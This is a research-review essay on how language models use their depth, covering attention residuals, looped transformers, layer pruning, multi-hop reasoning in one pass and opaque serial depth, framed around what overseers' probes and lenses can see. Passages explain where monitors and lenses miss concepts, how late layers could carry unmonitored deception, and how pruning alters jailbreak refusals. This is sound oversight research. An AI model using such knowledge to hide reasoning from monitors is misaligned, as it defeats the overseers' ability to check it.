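The evidence that LayerNorm Scaling makes depth useful is mixed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and found that those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models that gained layers during training used their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start, even when both had LayerNorm Scaling. LayerNorm Scaling evidently leaves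 some depth unused, and how much a model uses its later layers depends on the course of training as well as the architecture.

The training objective may also encourage refinement. A language model learns to predict every token of a maths problem, including the numbers in the question, which it can't guess. Csordás and colleagues suspected that late layers use their capacity to match the probabilities of these uncertain tokens. They trained some small models to predict whole arithmetic problems and others to predict only the answers. They then replaced one token's stream at a time with an average vector to see how late in the network the model still needed it. The models that learned to predict only the answers used more of their layers.

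This comparison used 244-million-parameter models and relied on visual inspection of four examples, so it is suggestive at best. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic barely changed how it handled individual problems, even when only the answers counted toward the training loss. If the training objective is a cause, its effects may be hard to undo after pretraining.

### Giving late layers direct access to early results

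Recent designs change the residual stream itself. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams and mix them between layers, as DeepSeek-V4 does. Attention residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted average of the earlier outputs:

```
input to layer ℓ = w₀ × embedding + w₁ × output₁ + … + w₍ℓ₋₁₎ × output₍ℓ₋₁₎
weights ≥ 0 and sum to 1, chosen separately for each token
```

The ordinary stream, by contrast, gives every earlier output a fixed weight of 1.

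Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, making the models narrower as they got deeper so that the total stayed the same. They counted two layers as strongly dependent if skipping the lower one changed the upper one's contribution by more than 45%, and as hard to swap if exchanging them changed the loss by more than 15%. The last two rows cover pairs from the last three quarters of 32-layer models:

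| | Pre-norm | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 16 layers | 2.759 | 2.729 | 2.751 |
| Loss with 32 layers | 2.782 | 2.699 | 2.718 |
| Strongly dependent pairs | 1% | 7% | 16% |
| Pairs that are hard to swap | 8% | 35% | 46% |

The pre-norm model got slightly worse as it became deeper and narrower, while the two new designs, attention residuals and hyper-connections, kept improving up to 70 layers. LayerNorm Scaling and the other normalization changes benefited little from depth. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still improved with depth, but the trend was no longer clear for hyper-connections, which may need more careful tuning at that size.

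Pre-norm models sometimes perform better when they are deeper. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model consistently beat a wider 9-layer one with the same number of parameters, about a billion. Nine layers may be too few. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, doubling the depth on a fixed budget makes a model about 1.4 times narrower, so the width term rises by about 40% while the depth term roughly halves. Adding layers stops helping once the increase in the width term outweighs the decrease in the depth term.

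In Wang and colleagues' pre-norm model, logit-lens readouts moved steadily towards the final prediction. With attention residuals, the readouts progressed much less regularly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that late layers retrieve and combine stored results. Greater dependence between late layers also leaves more room for a conclusion to form after the midpoint. A monitoring layer chosen on an ordinary Llama model might therefore be too early in one of these designs, even at the same relative depth.

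The versions of attention residuals used in large models may behave more like ordinary transformers. To save memory, block attention residuals add up the outputs within a block of layers and let later layers select only between blocks. Kimi K3 uses this arrangement, as does *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), with four transformer layers per block. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the block version did best with 20 layers and was worse with 32. The first 8 of the 32 layers were wasted because, until the first block was complete, layers in effect kept reprocessing the embedding instead of building on each other.

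DeepSeek-V4's hyper-connections have constraints that keep training stable. In the tests, this version did best with 24 layers, and its four streams blended into nearly the same direction over a long stack of layers. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen and colleagues of the Kimi Team (2026) found that adding attention residuals to a much larger model, with 48 billion parameters, made output sizes more uniform across depth and improved its scores on every task. More uniform outputs don't show that late layers depend on each other, which has so far been tested only in small models.

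### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same layers several times in one forward pass. In an ordinary model, layer 50 cannot use a skill stored in the weights of layer 10 unless the model learns it twice. A looped model can apply the same skill again to a later result. Csordás and colleagues found that MoEUT, a design with shared layers, used more of its depth on arithmetic than a standard transformer, even when it also had to predict the questions.

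Repeating a layer is less valuable than adding a new one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates that running a block of layers r times is worth about r to the power 0.46 distinct blocks, so four runs are worth about 1.9. But repetition may make depth easier to train. In *SMELT* (2026), the best ordinary model had 12 layers, and the best looped one had 12 distinct layers, some of which were repeated to make 18 steps. The paper suggests this is because repeated layers also receive training signals from their later runs, which are closer to the output.

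Looping complicates the choice of which layer to read. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, so layer 30 produces four different residual streams for each token. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after, so 16 repetitions make 68 steps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) fitted the Jacobian lens to both models and to Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 ordinary layers.

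The standard lens, fitted from each layer to the end of the network, showed only punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops. Wang and Reid then fitted separate lenses to the end of each loop, and these showed the missing concepts. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop showed words such as "boots" and "footwear", and the second showed "Italy". An overseer with only the standard lens could have concluded that the first three loops did nothing of interest.

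The lens fails across loops because Ouro's training requires the stream at the end of every loop to be readable as a next-token prediction. Each loop converts its results into that form, and the next loop converts them back. "Italy" is present on both sides of the boundary, but an average linear map can't capture the conversion. The plain logit lens works well at these boundaries. After the third loop, its top token already matches the model's final prediction for 92% of tokens.

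In Huginn, each lens worked only within the last one or two repetitions before its target. For a question about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", a series of lenses showed "Tokyo" from the second or third repetition to the last. When Wang and Reid used only four lenses with gaps between their targets, concepts seemed to build up with depth. The increase disappeared once they used a lens for every repetition, so it came from the varying distance to the lens targets, not from the model.

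Huginn recomputes such content instead of storing it. The model receives its encoded prompt again at every repetition, and when Wang and Reid stopped this halfway through, the answer faded from the lens within one repetition. Ouro can restore content in a similar way. Removing a single concept's direction during the second loop left all 42 previously correct answers intact, but removing ten directions left only 6. The second loop therefore did matter, despite the result of the single-direction test.

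The ordinary Qwen model provides some evidence that a middle band exists outside Claude. On a question about what the largest land animal eats, related but unspoken concepts did not appear in the lens below layer 20 but were common from layer 24 to layer 48 (38% to 75% of the way up). Some persisted into the top layers, so the upper boundary was less clear than in Sonnet 4.5.

Wang and Reid studied one looped model and one non-looped model, which also differ in size and training. Their results still give an overseer of a looped model reason to test a lens on known concepts at each repetition before trusting a blank readout. In Huginn, a lens fitted for one repetition can be reused for the others, because the lenses for different repetitions were almost identical when compared at the same distance from their targets.

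## What layer pruning shows about the late layers

Layer pruning permanently deletes whole layers from a trained model, usually to make it smaller and faster. It is a harsher test than temporarily skipping one layer, because the model may lose dozens at once. Some models can still answer exam questions after losing a third or more of their layers, but this does not prove that the deleted layers did nothing important.

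### Choosing which layers to remove

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a block of layers that barely turns the residual stream. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose the number of layers to remove, n.
2. Run ordinary text through the model. For every possible starting layer ℓ, measure the angular distance between the stream entering layer ℓ and the stream entering layer ℓ + n, and average it over the texts.
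3. Find the starting layer with the smallest distance.
4. Delete the n layers from there on, and feed the stream that used to enter the first of them straight into the layer after the last.
5. If necessary, heal the model with a little further training.

The angular distance is the angle between the two vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees:

```
d = arccos( cosine similarity of the two streams ) / π
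```

The angular distance between the two streams is 0 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. It is measured only at the last token of each text, because only that token's stream can depend on the whole text. After the block is deleted, the layer above the gap receives an input it never received in training. If the block barely changed the stream's direction, that input is close to the one the layer was trained on.

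Gromov and colleagues healed the pruned models with QLoRA, which compresses each weight to 4 bits and trains small additional matrices alongside the compressed weights. They trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, far less than pretraining uses.

The smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, although blocks that included the last layer changed the stream's direction a great deal. Growth of the stream partly explains the small distances. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, an eight-layer block starting after layer 10 would have an angular distance of 0.23, and one starting after layer 70 would have only 0.10. The algorithm would pick late layers even though every layer added something new. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a block is unimportant, and that conclusion depends on how the model performs without the block.

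Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy quickly fell to near chance without healing, but with healing this method did almost as well as the full algorithm. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the layers were removed and doesn't teach the model new knowledge, which is plausible given how little training it took. But the drop in accuracy before healing also shows that the original model relied on those layers.

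### Exam questions, next-token loss and maths

The experiments covered seven models with 32 to 80 layers. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy stayed fairly flat as layers were removed and then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first-generation Qwen models. The 80-layer Llama 2 70B could therefore lose more than 30 layers before its accuracy dropped to chance.

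Before healing, the loss on next-token prediction jumped at about the point where the exam scores collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed, even where MMLU scores collapsed. A healed model can thus predict web text reasonably well after losing the ability to answer the exam questions.

On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B got worse with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the late layers might matter for reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To test this, they had the model write out its thinking on MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat at first, which favours the reasoning explanation. But writing out its thinking didn't help even the unpruned model, which scored about 43% that way and 69% without it, so the test can't show much about whether pruning damages the written steps.

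### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes and did no healing. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When the change was away from the ends of the stack, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-token accuracy. Swapping did less harm than deleting, so some neighbouring layers can apparently work in either order. This would be surprising if each layer depended heavily on the one before.

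Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network can't tell what the current token is. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful. They propose four stages of inference to explain the pattern:

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and some heads link the pieces of a split word |
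| Feature engineering | Working out meaning from context | Probes for the sense of an ambiguous word peak near the middle, while logit-lens predictions are still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, readouts approach the final prediction, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Weakening unlikely candidates | In the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

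Two experiments provide evidence for the later stages. In the first, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than probes on single neurons, and sometimes more accurate than the model's own top prediction. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, although the model may not combine it as the probe does. In the second experiment, repeating a block of five layers from the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, which is the effect expected from sharpening.

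The stages describe averages. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can contribute to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The evidence for when prediction begins also depends on the logit lens, so representational drift may distort it.

Deleting layers one at a time can't show how much redundancy a model has left. If layers 50 and 55 supply the same fact, the model loses it only when both are deleted. This could be why deleting a single layer does so little harm, while the models that Gromov and colleagues pruned collapse suddenly after losing many layers.

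### Damage that a multiple-choice score hides

A multiple-choice score usually depends only on which of a few fixed options the model rates most probable. If pruning cuts the right option's lead over the next most probable one from 3 logits to 0.5, the score stays the same. But if the model sampled its answer from those two tokens, its chance of choosing the right one would fall from 95% to 62%.

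In a long answer, such errors accumulate. Suppose pruning raises the chance of an uncorrected mistake from 0.1% to 1% at each step, and that one mistake ruins the answer:

| Steps in the answer | Success before pruning | Success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 13.4% |

A one-step test would show a loss of less than a percentage point. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so long answers are less fragile than this unless pruning also damages that ability.

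### What healing restores

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed about a quarter of the layers from four models and tried to restore what they had lost. They had each unpruned model answer tens of thousands of prompts, then trained the pruned version on those answers using QLoRA. This generally worked better than training on the answers supplied with the datasets. The table gives the share of the original score that each model kept after healing, when the researchers chose layers by the similarity of their inputs and outputs:

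| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | School maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval+) | Code (MBPP+) | Summaries (XSUM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

Multiple-choice performance mostly returned, as did summarization in three of the four models. Maths and code recovered much less.

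The comparison understates the damage on multiple-choice tests, because even a model with no ability left scores points by guessing. With a weaker healing recipe, the pruned Llama model got 24.2% on MMLU, no better than chance, yet this counted as keeping 35.6% of its score. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, the healed Llama model in the table kept 82.6% of its score but only about 70% of its margin over guessing. But guessing can't explain the whole gap, since the same model kept nearly all of its margin over guessing on MMLU.

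Some of the damage appears before any errors can accumulate. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. After pruning, average accuracy fell to 29%. In Llama 3.1 8B, healing restored accuracy to about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. Deleting single layers near the middle of this model also caused large drops. In Qwen 2.5 7B, deleting layer 23 of 28 led to many unbalanced brackets in code. These layers evidently perform computations that the rest of the network can't immediately replace.

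The researchers also fully retrained three pruned models on GSM8K's training problems. Their test scores were 51.5% for Llama (79.3% before pruning), 65.2% for Qwen (89.4%), and 11.3% for Mistral (46.1%). These scores aren't upper limits on recovery. Llama reached 60.1% after healing on general data, which the researchers consider a less favourable setting, and Mistral reached 28.5% with reinforcement learning, though it had lost one layer fewer.

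Much longer training may not be enough either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues healed it further, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. Its developers reported better results after additional training stages that included maths and code.

### Long chains of reasoning

Pruning does even more damage on problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that normally solve more problems when they can write longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU declined gradually, but its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition, was near zero once a tenth of its layers were gone.

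The effect of removing one layer from this model is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that its performance on AIME collapsed with one pruning method, but averaged over three methods, it still solved 43% to 48% of the problems with 8,192 tokens of reasoning. After two or three layers were removed, extra reasoning helped little. In s1.1-7B, removing just one layer substantially harmed performance.

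The pruned models often got stuck repeating the same text. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, the share of looping responses rose from 30% to 83% after one layer was removed. The average number of verification steps per response also fell, from 2.2 to 0.9.

Healing on reasoning examples removed all the loops and brought verification back to 2.3 steps, but it didn't restore the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning. On one problem, the pruned model had kept repeating a true statement about the number 17. After healing, it gave an orderly argument for a wrong answer. An overseer reading the text would have spotted the damage more easily before healing.

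Newer models are no more robust to losing layers. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without fine-tuning it afterward. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for any token. The model still solved 63.5% of AIME 2026 problems on a single attempt after losing half of its experts, but only 0.4% after losing 30% of its layers. The two cuts aren't equivalent, because removing experts leaves the computation per token almost unchanged, while removing layers reduces it and leaves fewer sequential steps. Still, the results suggest that much of this model's spare capacity lies in the width of its layers rather than their number.

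### From removable to unimportant

The exam results don't show that an overseer can ignore the late layers, even those whose removal leaves every benchmark score unchanged.

A layer may be removable because other layers do the same work. Such a layer could contribute to every deception, and deleting it would still change nothing. Pruning also tests only what a layer adds to the residual stream, while a monitor usually reads the whole stream.

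The removed block may also make a small change that matters. Two streams with a cosine similarity of 0.99 have an angular distance of only 0.045, but the component of the second perpendicular to the first is still 14% as long as the second stream itself. That component could carry a signal that a probe would detect after the block but not before it.

Benchmark averages are a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model needs a layer for one input in a thousand, removing that layer lowers its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Song and Zheng found uneven losses when they narrowed the MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 30%. They took 28 coding problems that the original model had solved on every attempt and split them by the length of its answers. The pruned model succeeded on 65% of attempts at the problems with shorter answers but only 30% at those with longer answers, a difference in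 fragility that the original model's perfect score did not reveal.

Healing also changes the remaining layers, so a healed model shows what those layers can learn to do. That may differ from how the original model divided computation among its layers.

Pruning individual weights gives the clearest example of how removing part of a model can change its behaviour while barely affecting its benchmark scores. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights made it much less likely to comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, and the pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. The researchers chose these weights for their role in harmful responses,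 so pruning for efficiency would be unlikely to have the same effect.

### Probes and refusals after pruning

Other studies confirm that pruning can strengthen or weaken safety behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety. The paper's own method protects the parts of the model that matter for refusing harmful requests, and had refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning with the same amount of computation.

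In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) directly measured how pruning affects probes. They set half the weights in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, spread evenly over the layers, and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the residual stream at about 40% depth. On every dataset, these probes were less accurate than probes trained on the original model. The layers that best separated true from false stayed roughly the same, around layers 10 to 15 of 32, but the separation became much weaker when the researchers removed 65% of the weights.

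Fu and colleagues then tried to protect the probes by pruning the most informative layers less and the others more. This made the probes worse. The probes improved when the first ten layers also kept more of their weights, which makes sense if the middle layers depend on what the early ones supply. A probe's accuracy can therefore depend on layers that look uninformative by themselves.

Few studies seem to have measured how removing whole layers affects probes and refusals. Deleting layers above a probe can't change its score on a given text, because information only moves up the stack. A probe at layer 30 would give the same score if layers 40 to 55 were removed, even if the model then acted differently on what the probe detects. Deleting layers below the probe can change its score, and so can healing if it alters the weights of those layers. Fu and colleagues trained new probes after pruning,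 so their results show how much information about truth survived. A probe trained before pruning could do worse, so an overseer would have to test it again on the pruned model.

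## How many reasoning steps fit between input and output

Removing a few layers does the most damage to maths, code and long chains of reasoning. This may be because each step in these tasks needs the result of the one before, but small errors that add up over a long answer could also explain the damage. A more direct test for serial composition is to give a model a problem with several steps, without letting it write out the steps, and check whether later layers use results from earlier layers.

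Multi-hop questions can test how many reasoning steps a model fits into one forward pass. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to the number 8. If both hops happen in one forward pass, the second has to happen in a later layer than the first. The number of hops a model can make in one pass matters to an overseer because it limits how much of a plan the model can work out before any of it has to appear in text.

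### Harder problems, same layers

Csordás and colleagues expected a model that composes results to use more of its layers on problems with more steps, and to carry out the later steps in later layers. To check the first prediction, they calculated a depth score:

```
depth score = sum of (ℓ × importance of layer ℓ) / sum of importances
```

A layer's importance is how much skipping it at earlier tokens changes the computation in higher layers, or the model's output, at later tokens. The score is the average layer number weighted by importance, so it rises if late layers matter more.

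The researchers used 20 random problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard maths problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. In both Llama and Qwen 3 models, they found no sign that the depth score rose with difficulty or with the number of hops.

Csordás and colleagues tested the second prediction on single prompts by replacing one token's residual stream at a time with an uninformative average. In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of an arithmetic problem mattered until about halfway through the layers and hardly at all after that. The numbers needed for the last step stayed important no longer than those needed for the first. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the layers again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but still a fixed number regardless of the problem. The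 researchers conclude that the models process everything with a fixed circuit rather than breaking a problem into parts and building on the partial results.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang compared three tasks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and the AIME 2024 competition. They looked for the layer at which refinement begins, using the three measures they had applied to models of different sizes. These are the layers for the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B and for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning:

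| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Cosine similarity turns positive | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Base | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Base | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Long reasoning | Cosine similarity turns positive | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Long reasoning | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | 58 | 55 | 57 |
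| Long reasoning | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 61 | 58 | 58 |

The differences between tasks are small and inconsistent in direction. By the cosine measure, the turning point came three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of the study's twelve models, and no later in the other five. The later turning points could reflect the change from everyday language to maths. On the much harder AIME, the turning point came later than on GSM8K in three models, earlier in four and at the same layer in five.

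A hard problem also need not be hard at every token. If the text includes a written solution, a harder problem may have more steps, each needing no more depth than a step in an easy one. The depth measured over the text would then be the same for both problems.

Transformers can learn to use later layers for later steps. All the small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did so to some degree, especially the looped models trained to predict only the answers. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the looped model outscored the standard transformer when both were trained to predict only the answers (63% to 48%), but not when they were also trained to predict the questions (36% to 41%). The researchers list as an open question how large pretrained models solve multi-step problems without using more depth for them.

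### Replacing the unspoken step

The best evidence for serial composition comes from Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which translates the middle layers into words, to find the unspoken step in a question and then replace it. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 on the question about webs. At every token, the researchers swapped the stream's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", left the rest unchanged and let the pass continue. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

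They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the concept with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These results have a possible flaw. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, so that swapping it for "ant" also swaps a little of 8 for 6, and no second hop would be needed. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the "spider" swap worked through the answer contained in its vector, both swaps should work at the same depth. Instead, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, or about ten layers in a 60-layer model.

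The failed swaps are harder to interpret. The lens vector may capture only part of the concept, or the model may reach the answer another way, such as by recalling a memorized fact that web-spinning animals have eight legs. A model could also get the question itself wrong because it finishes the first hop after the layers whose weights link spiders to eight legs.

In a further experiment, the researchers identified the intermediate concept without the lens. For 90 two-hop questions, they built a vector for each concept by averaging the stream over other prompts that implied it. Swapping the part of this vector made up of lens vectors changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the lens vectors in later layers. So the small part of the stream that the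 lens can read accounts for most of the effect, and much of the remainder's effect comes from changing that part in later layers.

If a model composes results, the same intermediate concept should work with different second steps. Csordás and colleagues knew of no evidence for a mechanism that sometimes produces the output directly and sometimes supplies a result to another mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing for such reuse. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to fit China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the stream that the lens reads, or the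 lens vectors for numbers may match its representations poorly.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Both steps of a two-hop question could be lookups the model has practised many times. Arithmetic with arbitrary numbers provides a longer chain of steps that the model is less likely to have memorized. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42.

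At the last token of the prompt, none of the three numbers appeared in the lens during roughly the first third of the network. They then climbed the ranking together and separated at around 71% depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. The gap between 21 and 42 spans only about two sampled layers, so its size is uncertain. The researchers also report that patching activations confirmed this order and that the same depths were the ones that mattered for the calculation.

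Since the three numbers rise together at first, the model may compute rough versions of all of them in parallel and then finalize them one at a time. A decision that depends on the final result but doesn't appear in the output would form even later.

The model can do this kind of work even when it isn't about to state an answer. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in later layers and then "seven" in layers after that.

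### Whether the results conflict

The depth score would miss almost all of the chain from 21 to 49, because it counts a layer's effects on later tokens while keeping the text fixed. The calculation runs at the last token before the answer, and its main output is the answer. Once "49" is in the text, later tokens can attend to it there, so the layers that computed it don't have to pass anything else on.

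Even a chain that did affect later tokens could be hard to see in an average over layers. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, each of the first 40 layers has an importance of 1 and each of the other 40 has an importance of 0.1. The depth score is 24.1. If a harder problem needs an extra step at layer 60 and raises that layer's importance to 1, the score rises only to 24.9. With 20 examples for each difficulty level, noise could easily hide a difference of less than one layer.

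The erasure experiment is also compatible with serial composition, because it only measures how long the model depends on the streams of earlier tokens. A model could collect all the numbers at the last token by the middle of the stack, then add, multiply and add again in the layers above. The streams of the earlier number tokens would then all stop mattering at the same layer, as in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the steps ran in order. This explanation may not hold for every model, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that late layers still had to fetch numbers from earlier tokens.

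The swaps don't show that a model uses more depth for harder problems. A fixed circuit with one stage for finding the animal and another for looking up how many legs it has would produce the same results. That circuit would also fit the finding that depth doesn't grow with difficulty, as long as the problems need no more stages than it has.

Csordás and colleagues make the stronger claim that models do not build further on intermediate results in the second half of their layers. This conflicts with the Opus 4.5 result, in which 42 appeared after 21 well into the second half. The Claude models may differ from Llama and Qwen in size, training or architecture, and nobody outside Anthropic can check most of these differences. Repeating the swaps on Llama 3.1 70B, with questions of one to four hops, would show whether the models or the methods account for the disagreement. Until then, it is safer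 to read the claim as describing the typical token in the models tested than as a limit on what late layers can do.

### Counting operations

The experiments don't show how long such a chain could get. Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between points that people can read, is an upper limit on its length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates, rather than counting layers, because it isn't obvious whether a normalization, for example, should count as a layer. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The function may consist of several smooth pieces.

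A circuit's depth is its longest path from input to output. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size grows at most polynomially in the number of weights. The size limit rules out a huge table listing the right output for every input, whose depth would be about the number of input values. Current transformers are typically much shallower than such a table, so the limit matters mainly for possible future designs that are much deeper. The opaque serial depth of a whole system is the largest depth between consecutive readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens.

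Operations that can happen at the same time count as one level. Adding four numbers takes two levels, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero:

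```
first hidden layer:    multiply (1) + ReLU (1)                           = 2
second hidden layer:   multiply (1) + add four numbers (2) + ReLU (1)    = 4
output:                multiply (1) + add four numbers (2)               = 3
total                                                                    = 9
```

The result of 9 is only an upper bound, because a circuit of depth 1 computes the same function. With its weights fixed, the network maps one number to another, and the graph of that function is a line with a few bends. The rules allow any such function as a single gate. Large networks have no shortcut this simple, but a shallower circuit than the one found might still exist. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so researchers can only give an upper bound on the depth.

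### Ceilings for real models

Applying the same method to Google's Gemma 3 models by hand gave these upper bounds at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The bound also grows slowly with text length. For the 1B model it is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released an automatic calculator that takes seconds, while the manual count can take hours, but the calculator's bounds for these models are about 28% higher than the manual ones.

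A design that carries unreadable results from one token to the next has a much higher ceiling. With L layers, T tokens and a stream of width D, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds grow as follows. The last column uses 60 layers, 131,072 tokens, a width of 8,192 and, for continuous reasoning, 1,000 steps:

| Design | Bound grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log₂ T + log₂ D) | 1,800 |
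| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log₂ D | 1.7 million |
| Continuous reasoning | steps × L × (log₂ T + log₂ D) | 1.8 million |

In a transformer, a chain of reasoning steps can move to later tokens, but each move also takes it to a higher layer, so it ends after L layers. A recurrent network can pass its hidden state from token to token within one layer, which lets a chain run the length of the text. In continuous reasoning, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the bottom layer instead of writing a readable token, so the chain can go through the layers again. If a model can store unreadable memories and later build on them, no bound based on L, T and D applies.

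A model can be recurrent without having much more serial depth than a transformer. Mamba runs recurrently in practice, but an equivalent parallel calculation gives the same outputs with only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts Mamba close to ordinary transformers.

### What counts as readable

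All these figures depend on treating tokens as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, give a more specific but fairly permissive rule for when a system's intermediate outputs count as readable. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at those points, such as text, code or images. It must not gain new outputs that had no meaning in pretraining. Developers must also not use the tokens to encode some other kind of data, such as another model's activations.

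Under this rule, adding meaningless "thinking tokens" to the vocabulary multiplies the depth by the number of reasoning steps, just as continuous reasoning does. Ordinary training after pretraining doesn't change the depth, even if it garbles the written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues defined depth this way so that a developer can work it out before training a model. The drawback is that a model can have a low depth under this definition and still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

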